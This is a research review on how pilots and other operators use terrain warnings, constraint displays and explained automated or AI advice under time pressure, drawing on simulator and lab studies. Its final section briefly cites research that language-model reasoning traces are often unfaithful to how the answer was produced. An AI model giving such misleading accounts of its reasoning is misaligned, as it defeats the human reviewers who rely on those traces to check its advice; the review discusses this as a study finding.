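At 240 knots, a terrain display with a range of ten nautical miles shows a ridge about 150 seconds before the aircraft reaches it. A TAWS caution comes about 60 seconds before the ridge, so the crew has roughly 90 seconds to notice it before any alert. Reading the map took an average of 5.5 seconds at Volpe, which is about 6 percent of that period. After a warning, the same reading would take almost half of the 12 seconds in the ridge example.

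Before the warning, the crew also has more ways to recover from a mistake. They can look again, compare the map with a chart or ask the controller to confirm the heading, as the NLR crews did. If they wrongly refuse a descent, they usually lose a few minutes. After the warning, they may not have time to look again, and if they wrongly decide the ground is clear, they may hit it.

What the crew saw earlier may also affect how they respond to a warning. Pilots who have watched a ridge approach on the map have less to work out and may climb at once, but they may be more inclined to doubt the warning if they had concluded from the map that the way was clear. Such doubt is plausible because the three NLR crews who kept descending had formed a similar conclusion from their path and speed, but nobody has yet shown that a terrain display makes it more or less likely.

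An experiment could test this by giving crews the same sudden warning with the terrain display on, off, or appearing only when the alert sounds. The hazard would have to develop too late for the crew to avoid it before the warning, for instance after a late change of heading. Researchers would use both valid and false warnings, and measure when each crew began to climb and how many crews rejected the warning. *Part-Task Simulator Evaluations of Advanced Terrain Displays* (1993) reports an early study of the escape itself, in which participants flew away from terrain using a view from above, a side view or a three-dimensional view. Each view had limitations, and the results suggested that the views from above and from the side might work better together. However, a second view would also give pilots more to read when they have only seconds to respond.

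## Commands compared with displays of the reasons behind them

The map in the NLR experiment showed crews where the high ground was, but not whether their aircraft could climb over it, which depends on engine power, weight, speed and wind. TAWS instead gives a command without showing the reasoning behind it. In his Delft University of Technology thesis, *Supporting pilot terrain awareness through ecological interface design*, Clark Borst looked for the information that neither a picture of the terrain nor a terrain warning provides. The resulting display draws the aircraft's limits over the terrain, so that pilots can see whether a climb or a turn will avoid it.

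### Drawing the limits on action

Borst used ecological interface design, a method that Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced around 1990 for power stations and similar plants. The word "ecological" comes from the psychologist James Gibson, as van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) explain in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*. Gibson argued that people directly see what they can do in a place. A driver sees a stretch of road that is safe to enter, bounded by other cars and by the distance needed to stop, and steers within it without calculating anything. A pilot in cloud has no such view and must combine separate readings in their head. An ecological display draws the limits on what the operator can do, so that the safe options are almost as easy to see as the open road is for the driver.

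Ecological designers start from the physical laws and limits of the system, because these still apply when something happens that no procedure covers. Other designers often start from the operator's tasks and procedures. An ecological display is a status display because it leaves the choice to the operator, but it does more of the operator's calculation than a map does. It shows what the aircraft can do whether or not an alert has sounded, whereas the consonant displays that Pritchett and Hansman tested drew the alert's threshold.

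Mulder, Borst and van Paassen, in *Designing for Situation Awareness* (2017), list the questions pilots are left with when a computer gives advice without explaining it: why the computer proposes this solution, what will happen if they follow it, and what will happen if they don't.

### Reading the Delft overlay

The Delft researchers added their overlay to a synthetic vision display, a computer-drawn view of the terrain ahead. The overlay's main lines represent angles above or below the horizon, so the pilot can compare them by eye with the top of a ridge.

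A flight-path marker shows the angle at which the aircraft is climbing or descending. Another line shows how fast the aircraft's total energy is changing. That energy comes from its height and speed. The throttle controls the total, and the control column moves energy between height and speed. Mulder and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is too high and too slow on its approach, where the pilot can correct both errors by lowering the nose.

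Standard flight mechanics converts the energy rate into an angle:

sin(energy angle) = (thrust − drag) / weight = sin(flight-path angle) + acceleration / g

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. The energy angle is the climb angle that the aircraft could hold at its present thrust and drag without changing speed. The aircraft is slowing down when the flight-path marker is above the energy line and speeding up when the marker is below it.

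Suppose thrust exceeds drag by 8 percent of the aircraft's weight, which gives an energy angle of 4.6 degrees. A pilot who pulls up into an 8-degree climb without adding thrust loses about 1.1 knots every second, or more than 20 knots in 20 seconds if thrust and drag stay the same. The aircraft cannot hold that climb for long, even if its nose points safely above the ridge.

Two more lines show the steepest climbs the aircraft can sustain straight ahead and while turning. The turning limit is lower because a banked wing must produce more lift, which adds drag. Both limits refer to the path over the ground, so a tailwind lowers them. A "time-to-maneuver" box allows for the few seconds the pull-up takes. When the flight-path marker and the energy line both reach the straight-climb line, the aircraft has settled into that climb.

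In the earlier ridge example, a pilot flying at 240 knots needed 18 seconds to climb clear. If the steepest sustained climb is 6 degrees (another invented figure), the top of that ridge is about 770 feet above the aircraft. It appears 1.8 degrees above the horizon at 60 seconds away, 3.6 degrees at 30 seconds, and reaches the display's 6-degree line at 18 seconds. The pilot can therefore see the time budget shrink as the ridge rises towards the line. If an engine fails, the line drops and may immediately fall below the top of the ridge. The spoken command would still be "pull up", but the pilot could see that a straight climb was no longer enough and look for lower ground to one side.

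*An Ecological Approach to Support Pilot Terrain Awareness* (Sjer, Borst and colleagues, 2007) tested a related display for pilots who had lost all engine power and had to find somewhere to land. The display supported the pilots' awareness of the terrain much better than existing terrain avoidance systems did, especially their understanding of what the terrain meant for their options. However, the comparison favored the new display, because the existing systems are designed to keep aircraft away from the ground and offer little help in choosing a landing site.

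### The overlay compared with a command display

*Ecological Synthetic Vision Display to Support Pilot Terrain Awareness* (Borst, Mulder and van Paassen, 2009) compared the terrain overlay with a command display. Pilots had better situation awareness with the overlay and made better decisions in unanticipated events. Borst's thesis reports more generally that ecological displays made pilots more aware of what the aircraft could do and more actively involved in deciding how to avoid the ground.

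An overlay can help most in events that designers didn't anticipate. When they did anticipate the event, their command is usually right, and Horvitz and Barry argue that information has no benefit if it doesn't change the decision.

Being more involved in the decision could also delay pilots' response. Pilots who use the overlay to work out an escape might start it later than pilots who obey a command. Pilots who can see exactly how steeply they can climb might also choose to delay the climb. Either delay would reduce their margin above the ground, and an overlay that was faster to read would prevent only the first.

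The researchers also had to choose the unanticipated events, so their results show that the overlay can help when such an event happens, but not how often that is in real flying. The choice between the displays depends heavily on that frequency.

### A helicopter pilot with seconds to decide

Decisions about avoiding terrain in a small jet can take tens of seconds or minutes. *Design and evaluation of a constraint-based head-up display for helicopter obstacle avoidance* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar comparison for a task that allowed only a few seconds. Twelve pilots flew a simulated helicopter along a pipeline at 30 feet and 60 knots, and had to clear lines of 80-foot trees by at least 10 feet.

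Every pilot had a head-up display, which projects symbols onto the view ahead. The display drew a red outline 10 feet outside each obstacle. In some runs, pilots also had a command symbol, an arrow that filled up as the helicopter approached the trees and showed when to pull up. The arrow changed to a cross if the helicopter could no longer climb over the trees at its current speed. In other runs, pilots had a symbol that showed only the steepest climb they could achieve, and they had to compare it with the trees.

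The same calculation produced both symbols. At 60 knots, the helicopter could sustain a climb of 19.5 degrees. But it would travel about 25 metres during the 0.8 seconds allowed for the pilot's reaction, and the pull-up would use the equivalent of another 61 metres. If the trees were 120 metres away, about 34 metres would remain for the full climb. The climb would average 5.8 degrees over the whole distance, and the display used this as the limit.

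In one-sixth of the climbs, the researchers made the obstacle detector fail until the trees were 50 metres away, instead of the usual 300. The arrow gave no advice before then. The climb-limit symbol used no obstacle data, so the failure did not affect it. In poor visibility, pilots could see the trees themselves only from 200 metres, which left 0.7 seconds before the top of the safety margin reached the climb limit. With a working detector they had 3.9 seconds. (The displayed limit was cautious at these distances. By the same equations, the true last moment came about 1.4 seconds later.)

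Neither symbol significantly changed pilots' performance or safety. When the detector failed, pilots with only the basic display passed too low in 17 percent of cases in good visibility and 19 percent in poor visibility. The lowest rates were 8 percent in good visibility, with the climb limit, and 10 percent in poor visibility, with the arrow. Each percentage is based on 48 failures, so 17 and 8 percent represent eight and four low passes.

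Pilots had fewer low passes with the arrow than with the basic display, which doesn't support Friesen and colleagues' expectation that the arrow would give pilots a false sense of security and make detector failures more dangerous. Pilots had the fewest low passes with the climb limit in three of the four combinations of visibility and detector state, but the differences are too small to show that it protects pilots better than a command.

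On a scale from 1 to 7, the pilots' average confidence in the arrow fell from 6.17 in normal runs to 4.42 when the detector failed, while their confidence in the climb limit hardly changed (5.00 and 4.92). Friesen and colleagues cite earlier work by Borst's group, in which pilots of a simulated Cessna jet similarly preferred advice in normal situations and the ecological display when systems failed. Pilots may therefore choose a command display if designers ask them about ordinary flights.

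Workload ratings tended to be lower with the climb limit, but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.10). The lower confidence in the climb limit came entirely from pilots with fewer than 1,000 flight hours. Inexperienced pilots may find it harder to use a display that leaves the timing to them.

The experiment might have missed a real difference because some pilots occasionally ignored both symbols and looked at the trees. The pilots also knew that detector failures would occur and that climbing was the only way out, so they had little to work out even during a failure, and a display showing several options was unlikely to help much.

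### Advice that is wrong

In the helicopter experiment, the failed detector left pilots without advice. Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment (*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*) also tested wrong advice. Its decision aid was a "smart icing system". According to Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), such a system uses the whole aircraft as an ice sensor by measuring in real time how ice affects the aircraft's performance and control.

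Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches, for a total of 540. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the icing condition was familiar, when the ice began to form and whether the pilot was using the autopilot.

Inaccurate information left pilots worse off than having no aid, especially with command displays. It was also particularly harmful in unfamiliar icing. In familiar icing, pilots may have noticed that the advice did not match what they expected. In unfamiliar icing, they would have had less to check it against, which is a problem for any design that relies on operators to catch errors in rare events.

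Wrong information could still mislead pilots who used the status display. The display shows the computer's assessment of the situation, and a pilot who reasons correctly from a wrong assessment can choose the wrong action. But the pilot has one more chance to notice the error, because he or she must decide what action to take based on the assessment.

Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be preferable to commands in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. Perfect reliability is a very demanding condition, and whether it is justified depends on how much a correct command helps.

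### How reliable a command must be

Let r be the share of events in which the command is right. Let B be the average advantage of the command display over the status display in those events, and W its average disadvantage in the others. The command display gives the better result overall if

r·B > (1−r)·W, or r > W / (B + W)

If a wrong command does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good, the command must be right in more than 95 percent of events to be a better choice than a status display. If it does 1,000 times as much harm, the command must be right in more than 99.9 percent. When a status display with accurate information works almost as well as a right command, the command adds little benefit and must be almost perfect, as Sarter and Schroeder recommend. But if a command lets pilots act several seconds sooner when very little time is left, the benefit could be large, and a less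 than perfect command could still be the better choice.

The harm from a wrong command varies greatly. A false "pull up" usually results in an unnecessary climb. The harm is much larger when a straight climb is the wrong escape, for example because the aircraft has lost power. Commands can therefore be the right choice even for a warning system that gives many false alerts, as long as obeying a false command does little harm and the commanded action nearly always works when the danger is real.

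Commands have an advantage wherever designers can work out the right response beforehand. Engineers can spend months comparing escape manoeuvres, and crews can practise the chosen one until it takes little thought, whereas a pilot reading a display of limits has to choose in seconds. Commands can also coordinate people. TCAS gives two aircraft opposite commands, whereas two pilots who each picked a sensible manoeuvre from a display might both climb.

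Showing the reasons can help because designers cannot foresee every event, and the computer usually has data on only part of the situation. Mulder and colleagues point out that an automated system may account for traffic but not terrain. Its advice could then steer a pilot away from another aircraft and towards a hill. A pilot who can see why the computer advises a turn, and which other turns would work, can choose one that avoids both. Such a display may also keep working after a partial failure, as the climb limit did when the obstacle detector failed.

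But the drawn limits come from calculations too, and designers can get those wrong. Van Paassen and colleagues describe an early Delft display that marked the headings and speeds that would bring an aircraft too close to its neighbours. The designers had assumed that aircraft turn instantly, so a pilot who chose a heading just outside the marked zone would still have been in conflict by the end of the turn. Later versions allowed for the time spent turning. Similarly, if a terrain overlay was calculated for more engine power than the aircraft had, pilots could hit a ridge even if they read the overlay correctly.

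Ecological displays also take skill to read. Mulder and colleagues reject the idea that they quickly turn novices into experts, because a complex task needs a complex display. The need for skill may matter less when there is plenty of time. *Ecological Approach to Pilot Situation Awareness*, another Delft thesis, concludes that an ecological traffic display without explicit advice can be as safe and effective as displays that mainly give advice. But systems for keeping aircraft apart work three to five minutes ahead, while the ridge example leaves only 12 seconds after a warning. The thesis also warns that as designers add more limits, the display may become too complex to use without advice.

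### Combining a command with a picture

An experiment on taxiing suggests that pilots can benefit from having both commands and displays of the reasons behind them. In *Comparing Pilots' Taxi Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload*, Wilson, Hooey and colleagues (2002) asked 27 pilots to taxi a simulated Boeing 737 around Dallas-Fort Worth airport in poor visibility. Each pilot completed seven runs of about six minutes with each of three head-up displays.

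The command display had a circle that moved left or right inside a larger fixed circle, and the pilot steered to keep the two concentric. It also had a small plan of the next 50 metres of the route. The situation display drew the centreline and a row of cones along the taxiway edges so that they seemed to be part of the scene outside, and it marked turns with extra signs. The combined display had the circles, the cones and the centreline, but not the plan or the extra signs.

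| | Command | Situation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (knots) | 14.7 | 17.3 | 17.4 |
| Error from the centreline (feet) | 5.66 | 4.86 | 4.20 |
| Situation awareness (1–5) | 3.84 | 4.31 | 4.31 |
| Workload (1–5) | 3.48 | 2.69 | 2.69 |

Pilots did worst with the command display on every measure, including the steering accuracy it was meant to improve. Wilson and colleagues suggest that pilots overcorrected for small errors and fixated on the symbols. Pilots reported looking at the command display more often when they should have been looking outside.

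Commands can therefore demand a lot of attention even in a routine task. But steering a taxiing aircraft requires constant small corrections, so pilots had to keep checking the circle, whereas a pilot who hears "pull up" does not have to keep looking at anything to know what to do. The displays also differed in form, since the cones moved with the outside scene while the circles stayed near one place on the display. At 14.7 knots, an aircraft covers 50 metres of route in less than seven seconds, which may have made pilots slow down.

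Pilots steered more accurately with the combined display than with the situation display alone, and adding the command made no measurable difference to their speed, awareness or workload. Wilson and colleagues think pilots may have relied mainly on the situation display and used the command circle only when they needed to steer precisely.

That result may not carry over to time-critical alerts, because the command and the picture led pilots along the same route and the pilots faced no sudden emergency. A command that the picture contradicts would be a harder test, but neither the helicopter nor the icing experiment included a combined display. *Ecological Approach to Pilot Situation Awareness* argues that drawing the limits would help pilots judge the computer's advice and find an alternative if it failed. Pritchett's experiments suggest that an apparent contradiction could also make pilots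 hesitate over good advice.

A pilot responds fastest by acting on a command before reading the picture, but gets full protection from a wrong command only by reading the picture first. With a ground warning, the pilot may be able to get most of both benefits, because starting to climb usually leaves other options open. The pilot can pull up at once, then use the overlay to see whether the climb will clear the ridge or whether the aircraft must also turn. Acting first would be much riskier if the operator could not undo the action, such as shutting down an engine close to the ground.

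## Explanations of automated and AI advice under time pressure

A decision aid can support its advice with words and numbers as well as pictures. A computer that recommends an airport might also show the weather report it used, a crosswind that rules out another runway, or the chance of landing at the first attempt. Operators have to read each addition to benefit from it, and each helps them check a different part of the advice.

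### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose an airliner cannot land at its destination and a computer recommends another airport. The pilot could see any of four kinds of explanation:

| Kind | Invented example | What the pilot needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs used | The weather report and runway length | A second source, and knowledge of what the computer leaves out |
| Reason for the advice | "The nearer airport has too much crosswind" | Knowledge of crosswind limits and of what else matters |
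| Confidence | "80 percent sure that this is the best airport" | A record of how often the computer is right when it gives that figure |
| Expected result | "90 percent chance of landing at the first attempt" | An independent estimate of the risk |

Transparency is how much a system shows its operator about what it is doing, why, and what result it predicts. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues take these three questions from a model by Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory. They note that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the predicted result, and that reading the reasons might delay the decision too much.

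Other researchers define levels of transparency differently. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) uses a scale in which low transparency covers the system's basic plan, medium covers its reasons, and high covers its confidence. Two experiments can therefore both increase "transparency" while adding different information.

Confidence in a piece of advice is easy to confuse with the chance that following it will succeed. A computer may calculate that an airport is almost certainly the best one available, but that the chance of landing there at the first attempt is only 55 percent. A pilot who reads the 55 percent as doubt about the advice may spend time looking for a better airport that does not exist.

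### A reason for suspecting a ship

Patton and colleagues tested whether a one-sentence reason helps people use automated advice. They asked 126 people recruited online to find the one hostile ship among six on a screen. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship by moving closer or shadowed it by copying its movements. Participants moved their ship one step, watched how the others moved, and repeated this 5 to 35 times before answering. About a quarter of every ship's moves were random, so a single suspicious move was weak evidence of hostility.

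In 16 of the 26 rounds, an aid highlighted the most suspicious ship from the sixth move on. It was right 87 percent of the time. Half of the participants also saw a reason below the map, for example that Ship 2 had shadowed their ship on 13 of the previous 15 moves.

The aid itself raised accuracy from roughly 50 percent to 75 percent and reduced the number of moves participants needed from 20 to about 16. Adding the reason made no reliable difference to accuracy (p = 0.45) or to the number of moves (16.5 with it and 15.1 without, p = 0.24), but it raised participants' trust in the aid from 5.03 to 5.49 on a scale of 1 to 7. The researchers did not measure workload.

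Participants set their own pace and took about two seconds per move, so a typical answer took about half a minute. The group given reasons spent 2.3 seconds on the move when the reason first appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds on the move before. The group without reasons did not slow down at that point.

The extra 0.6 seconds seems too short for reading the whole sentence. The sentence about Ship 2 had 15 words, which would take nearly four seconds to read at an ordinary speed of about four words a second. Participants may have picked out only the ship's number and behaviour, or a few may have read everything while the rest read nothing. Patton and colleagues suspect that many ignored the text after it first appeared, because looking at it repeatedly took effort.

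The sentence may also have told participants little that they could not see for themselves once the highlight had shown them where to look. When they chose the right ship, they correctly identified its behaviour as hunting or shadowing 93 percent of the time, with or without the reason. They also had to remember how several ships had moved, which may have left little attention for reading.

This result is not typical. Reviews by Bhaskara's and van de Merwe's groups and a meta-analysis by Sargent's group, all cited by Patton and colleagues, indicate that people usually perform better with an automated system when they can see its reasons. The gain was clearest when people were responding to a system's suggestions. There are exceptions, and in a few experiments explanations made performance worse. Patton's group, citing Tatasciore and colleagues, suggests that the benefit may disappear as tasks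 become harder, because reading the explanation takes attention away from the task.

### Diversion advice and pilots' trust

NASA developed an emergency landing planner that recommends a route and runway when an aircraft has to divert. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) describes an earlier simulator study in which pilots with the planner generally made quicker and better decisions in very poor weather. However, many pilots preferred long runways even when a shorter one had better weather, and those who chose a worse diversion for its longer runway tended to crash. The planner had calculated the risk but did not show it clearly on the screen.

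Ho and colleagues then tested whether showing more of the planner's assessment would change pilots' opinions of it. Twelve airline pilots worked through six emergencies on slides and rated and ranked the possible diversions. They always saw the planner's inputs, such as weather and runway length. In some runs they also saw the chance of landing successfully at the first attempt, and in others they saw both that chance and the reasons for it, such as a crosswind too high for a safe landing.

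Pilots trusted the planner most when they could see its reasons, and their safety ratings were then closer to the planner's. For both ratings, the only reliable difference was between seeing just the inputs and seeing everything. Workload ratings did not change significantly, and all twelve pilots preferred to see the reasons.

The pilots had no time limit, so the experiment cannot show whether the reasons would be worth reading in an emergency. Closer agreement with the planner also does not mean that the pilots' judgments became more accurate, because the planner could be wrong.

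Sadler and colleagues used the same three levels of explanation in a more realistic simulation. Twelve pilots acted as a ground operator who had to divert six aircraft in each of six scenarios. The researchers describe the scenarios as time-pressured but don't state a time limit.

Trust again rose with more explanation, and pilots checked the advice less. When they saw only the recommendation and basic data, they looked at the airport's weather broadcast or landing charts in 62 to 65 percent of cases. When they also saw the chance of success, with or without reasons, they did so in 28 to 44 percent. Adding reasons seemed to have little effect beyond that of showing the chance of success.

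Less checking may have saved time, because one number may have replaced a much longer search. Pilots had to go through several menus to find the weather and charts, and many complained about it in interviews afterwards. But Sadler and colleagues do not report decision times, workload or an independent measure of accuracy. They also set up the scenarios so that the planner's recommendation was always the best option by its own calculation. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the pilots who stopped checking would have missed a bad recommendation.

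The abstract also reports that pilots agreed with the recommendations more often when they had more explanation, but this result was not statistically significant (p > 0.10). The firmest findings, that trust rose and checking fell, do not show that the pilots made better decisions.

When the chance of landing was at least 80 percent, showing pilots that figure reduced how often they looked into other airports from 74 percent of cases to 38 percent. When the best available chance was only 40 to 65 percent, they looked elsewhere in 76 percent of cases, about as often as without the figure. Sadler and colleagues suggest that pilots believed the planner's estimate of the risk but not that it had found the best airport.

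The planner showed pilots the expected result of its recommendation but not how confident it was in that choice. Showing the chance of landing at the second-best airport would have helped. If the recommended airport offers a 55 percent chance and the next best offers 30 percent, a pilot who accepts those estimates gains nothing by searching for another airport. A pilot who sees only the 55 percent has reason to worry and must read more to find out whether another airport is better.

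### More data alongside the advice

Showing an operator more data does not necessarily explain a recommendation. In *Effects of Information Availability on Workload and Situation Awareness*, Trapsilawati and Chen gave 30 air traffic controllers in Singapore extra displays of where aircraft were going. The controllers managed simulated traffic with a density of 60 aircraft. In two of their three sessions, a computer suggested how to resolve each conflict two minutes before it would happen.

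One group of controllers had only the usual radar and flight strips. A second group could also call up an aircraft's height along its route, and a third could call up its predicted height, speed, position and rate of climb along the route. These displays showed inputs and expected results, but not why the computer preferred one manoeuvre to another.

| | Usual equipment | Height display | Full trajectory display |
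|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0–100) | 73.7 | 61.9 | 67.4 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 59% | 72% | 57% |

The height display reduced workload reliably compared with the usual equipment (p = 0.02), but the full display did not (p = 0.18), although it contained the same height information. Situation awareness followed a similar pattern, but the overall difference was marginal (p = 0.08). With ten controllers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the full display.

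Trapsilawati and Chen think the full display overloaded the controllers. The height graph showed information that the radar gave only as numbers beside each aircraft, whereas the plan view partly repeated what the controllers could already see. Trapsilawati and Chen also suggest that controllers needed more training with the new displays. They do not report response times or how well the controllers resolved conflicts, so the lower workload is not evidence of faster or safer decisions.

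### Explaining who has control

Automation can also explain why it is taking over a task. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 24 US Army aviators. Each did four simulated tasks at once: answering warning lights, changing radio settings, keeping a moving circle on target and managing fuel. When a computer model estimated that the workload was too high, it suggested automating one task or took the task over.

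In half the runs, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds that triggered a handover. The panel also let aviators change some settings, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the explanation from that of having more control.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and made multitasking less efficient, and they recommend leaving it out in demanding operations. The detailed figures do not clearly support their conclusion. Average ratings on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire were almost identical, at 61.0 with the panel and 61.4 without it. The average multitasking score was −0.80 with the panel and −0.63 without it. The researchers reversed the sign of the performance scores so that a higher number would mean more workload, so these averages would mean that aviators multitasked better with the panel.

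Their conclusion relies on a test that combined ten measures. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but it mainly shows that the panel changed the overall pattern across those measures. Whether the combined score rises or falls depends on how the researchers combine the measures and which sign they give each one. Unless the published averages contain an error, they are hard to read as evidence that the panel increased workload.

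The results for situation awareness have a similar problem. The researchers paused the simulation and asked the aviators questions about it. Aviators understood the current situation better without the panel (0.78 compared with 0.70, where 1 is perfect). By the published averages, they predicted what would happen next much better with it (0.63 compared with 0.29), yet Vogl and colleagues report that prediction was also better without it.

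Choosing when to hand over a task had clearer effects. Aviators who could accept or refuse each suggestion scored 0.84 for understanding the situation, compared with 0.64 when the computer switched tasks by itself. They also did better on the radio task, and their behaviour showed more trust in the automation. The panel showing the computer's reasons had no reliable effect on trust, so being able to decide seems to have mattered more.

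### How much time the participants had

These experiments differ from a ground warning mainly in how much time participants had to use the explanation.

| Experiment | Time available | Accuracy | Response time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patton and colleagues | Own pace, about 30 s per answer | No reliable change | 0.6 s longer when the reason first appeared | Not measured |
| Ho and colleagues | No limit | Only agreement measured | Not reported | No reliable change |
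| Sadler and colleagues | Time pressure, limit not given | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Trapsilawati and Chen | Advice 2 minutes before a conflict | Not reported | Not reported | Lower with the height display only |
| Vogl and colleagues | 5 s to answer each warning light | Better score for the lights, by the published averages | Included in that score | Ratings unchanged |

The strictest deadline was in the Army experiment, where each warning light went out after five seconds. The task score, which combined accuracy and reaction time, averaged 67.5 with the panel and 65.2 without it (p = 0.001). If the figures are right, the extra panel did not slow the aviators down even on a five-second task. However, the panel explained how the computer divided the work, not what the lights meant. The automation also sometimes handled the lights, so the score may partly reflect how often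 it did.

The reviews cited by Patton and colleagues therefore indicate that explanations can improve performance, and explanations do not always slow people down. The experiments in the table do not show that this would hold for a pilot with 12 seconds to start climbing. An added 0.6 seconds would take 5 percent of that time, which is acceptable if the explanation is useful, but reading a 15-word sentence in full would take almost a third of the 12 seconds.

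A better test would give people the same advice and explanation under several deadlines. If the explanation helped at 60 seconds but not at 10, researchers could attribute the change to time pressure. Comparing a self-paced search for ships with a diversion planner cannot isolate the effect of time pressure, because the tasks, people and explanations also differ.

### AI advice against a deadline

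AI systems can give much longer explanations than the aids in these experiments did. A large language model, which generates text from patterns learned in data, can produce a paragraph of reasons for every recommendation. People may have to act on such advice quickly in fields such as emergency medicine and monitoring computer networks for attacks.

In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US emergency medical clinicians about the technology they use and the AI support they might accept. The clinicians worried about reliability, privacy, their professional autonomy and extra steps in their work. Interviews can show which explanations clinicians expect to be a burden, but not how quickly or accurately they would treat patients when given those explanations.

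Experiments cited by Hou and colleagues suggest that people rely more on AI advice when they have little time to look at a case before the advice arrives. People who had enough time afterwards evaluated the advice better and were less likely to follow it blindly. A paramedic might therefore question a suggestion during the drive to the scene but accept the same suggestion without question beside a patient who is getting worse.

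Stress may also affect the thinking that an explanation requires. Hou and colleagues describe a simulated heart emergency in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but communicated less well and remembered less of the case afterwards. A checklist step is something like a command, because the clinician immediately knows what to do. To judge an AI's reasons, the clinician has to recall details of the case and compare them with the explanation, so stress could make checking advice harder than following it.

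Using the AI could also leave the clinician knowing less about the patient, which would make its advice harder to check. If software watches the patient's vital signs, the paramedic may pay less attention to small changes in them. Hou and colleagues point out that people who monitor an automated system detect its failures more slowly than people doing the task themselves. Someone who has been following the readings can more easily assess an explanation that refers to a gradual fall in blood pressure.

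In network security, reading time adds up across many alerts. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) discusses AI systems that investigate suspicious events and write a reasoning trace, a step-by-step justification for a person to review. It cites an industry survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67 percent of them and reported that 83 percent were false.

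Suppose each alert came with a 300-word trace. At four words a second, one trace would take 75 seconds to read. Reading all 4,484 each day would take about 93 hours, which would occupy nearly four people around the clock before anyone investigated or fixed anything. The time an analyst spends reading one explanation delays the response to every alert behind it in the queue, even if the first alert was not urgent.

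Conklin and colleagues give the example of a sailor on a submarine who monitors both the combat system and a network of nearly a thousand devices. The sailor's workload rises when the submarine is near the surface or surrounded by other vessels, which is also when an attack on the network could do the most damage. They propose estimating workload from data such as depth and the number of nearby vessels, and sending fewer low-value alerts when workload is high.

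The paper describes a concept and reports no experimental results. Its central claim, that such data can predict when people will review AI output less well, is a hypothesis to test. Even if that hypothesis is wrong, nobody can check every recommendation by reading its explanation if traces arrive faster than people can read them.

### When an explanation exposes wrong advice

The usual argument for explanations is that they let people follow good advice and reject bad advice. To reject a wrong recommendation, the operator needs an explanation that makes the error visible, and enough knowledge and time to recognise it.

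Seeing the aid's reason did not make Patton and colleagues' participants reliably better at rejecting wrong advice. When the aid highlighted the wrong ship, they followed it in 68 percent of rounds without the reason and 74 percent with it. This difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.39). Each participant saw only about two wrong recommendations, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

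Participants rejected correct advice about as often as they followed wrong advice. They followed the aid in 87 percent of all rounds and in 71 percent of the rounds where it was wrong. Since it was wrong in about 13 percent of rounds, they followed wrong advice in about 9 percent of all rounds (0.13 × 0.71). They rejected correct advice in about another 9 percent. Someone who always followed the aid would have picked the right ship 87 percent of the time, more often than participants did using their own judgment, so an explanation that only made them more suspicious would not have helped.

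The aid's reason could also be true when its advice was wrong. The aid counted how often a ship had moved as a hostile one would. If a participant happened to travel in the same direction as a harmless patrol ship, the count would rise and the aid could highlight the patrol ship. Its reason, that the ships had moved in parallel, would be true, so checking the count would not reveal the mistake.

Participants could test the advice by turning. A shadowing ship would copy the turn about 75 percent of the time. A patrol ship continuing on its own course would match it only about 8 percent of the time, if its random moves were spread evenly over the other three directions. One copied turn would be about nine times as likely from a shadowing ship. The test took about two seconds, and participants could repeat it. A pilot who hears "pull up" can't safely test the warning, because flying on to check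 uses up the time needed to escape.

Ho and colleagues looked at advice that was wrong because an automated planner lacked an important fact. In three of their six emergencies, the planner lacked information about a problem the pilots knew of: a seriously ill passenger, a shattered windshield, or a loss of cabin pressure. It still ranked diversions by the safety of the flight and landing, so it could recommend an airport without suitable medical or maintenance facilities.

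When the planner lacked facts that the pilots had, the pilots should have departed from its ranking, and they generally did. The correlation between their rankings and the planner's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, averaged 0.26 in these cases, compared with 0.67 when both had the same information. When the planner lacked facts, the correlation was 0.42 if the screen showed its reasons and 0.20 if the screen showed only the inputs. Ho and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have been too convincing, but the increase was not statistically significant, and differences between the emergencies may have caused it.

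The reasons about crosswind and visibility could all have been correct in those cases, but the pilot needed to notice that they did not mention the sick passenger. A list of inputs makes this kind of error easier to find than reasons do, but only for someone who knows what should be on the list. Airline pilots know this, and these pilots had unlimited time, yet the reasons may still have drawn some of them towards the planner's view.

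Other errors come from a faulty input, such as a wrong aircraft position. Showing the input exposes the fault only if the operator has another source to compare it with. A terrain display that shares its database with the warning computer is not an independent source. If an AI's advice relies on a pulse reading, a paramedic can check it independently by taking the patient's pulse by hand, but this takes several seconds, which the paramedic may not have.

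A language model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. Conklin and colleagues cite research showing that reasoning traces are often unfaithful to the computation that produced them. Patton's aid, by contrast, counted moves and reported the count, so its explanation gave the real basis for its choice. An analyst who finds every step of a language model's trace sensible has checked an argument for the answer, but that argument may not be what produced the answer. The analyst can still compare the trace's claims with the network's records, but that takes longer than reading the trace.

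Raising trust can be useful when people reject too much good advice. An explanation that makes operators more willing to obey alerts would make them less likely to reject a valid one, though it could also make them less likely to catch a false one. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a ground warning, but it would be much more dangerous for a drug dose, where obeying wrong advice could itself cause the emergency.

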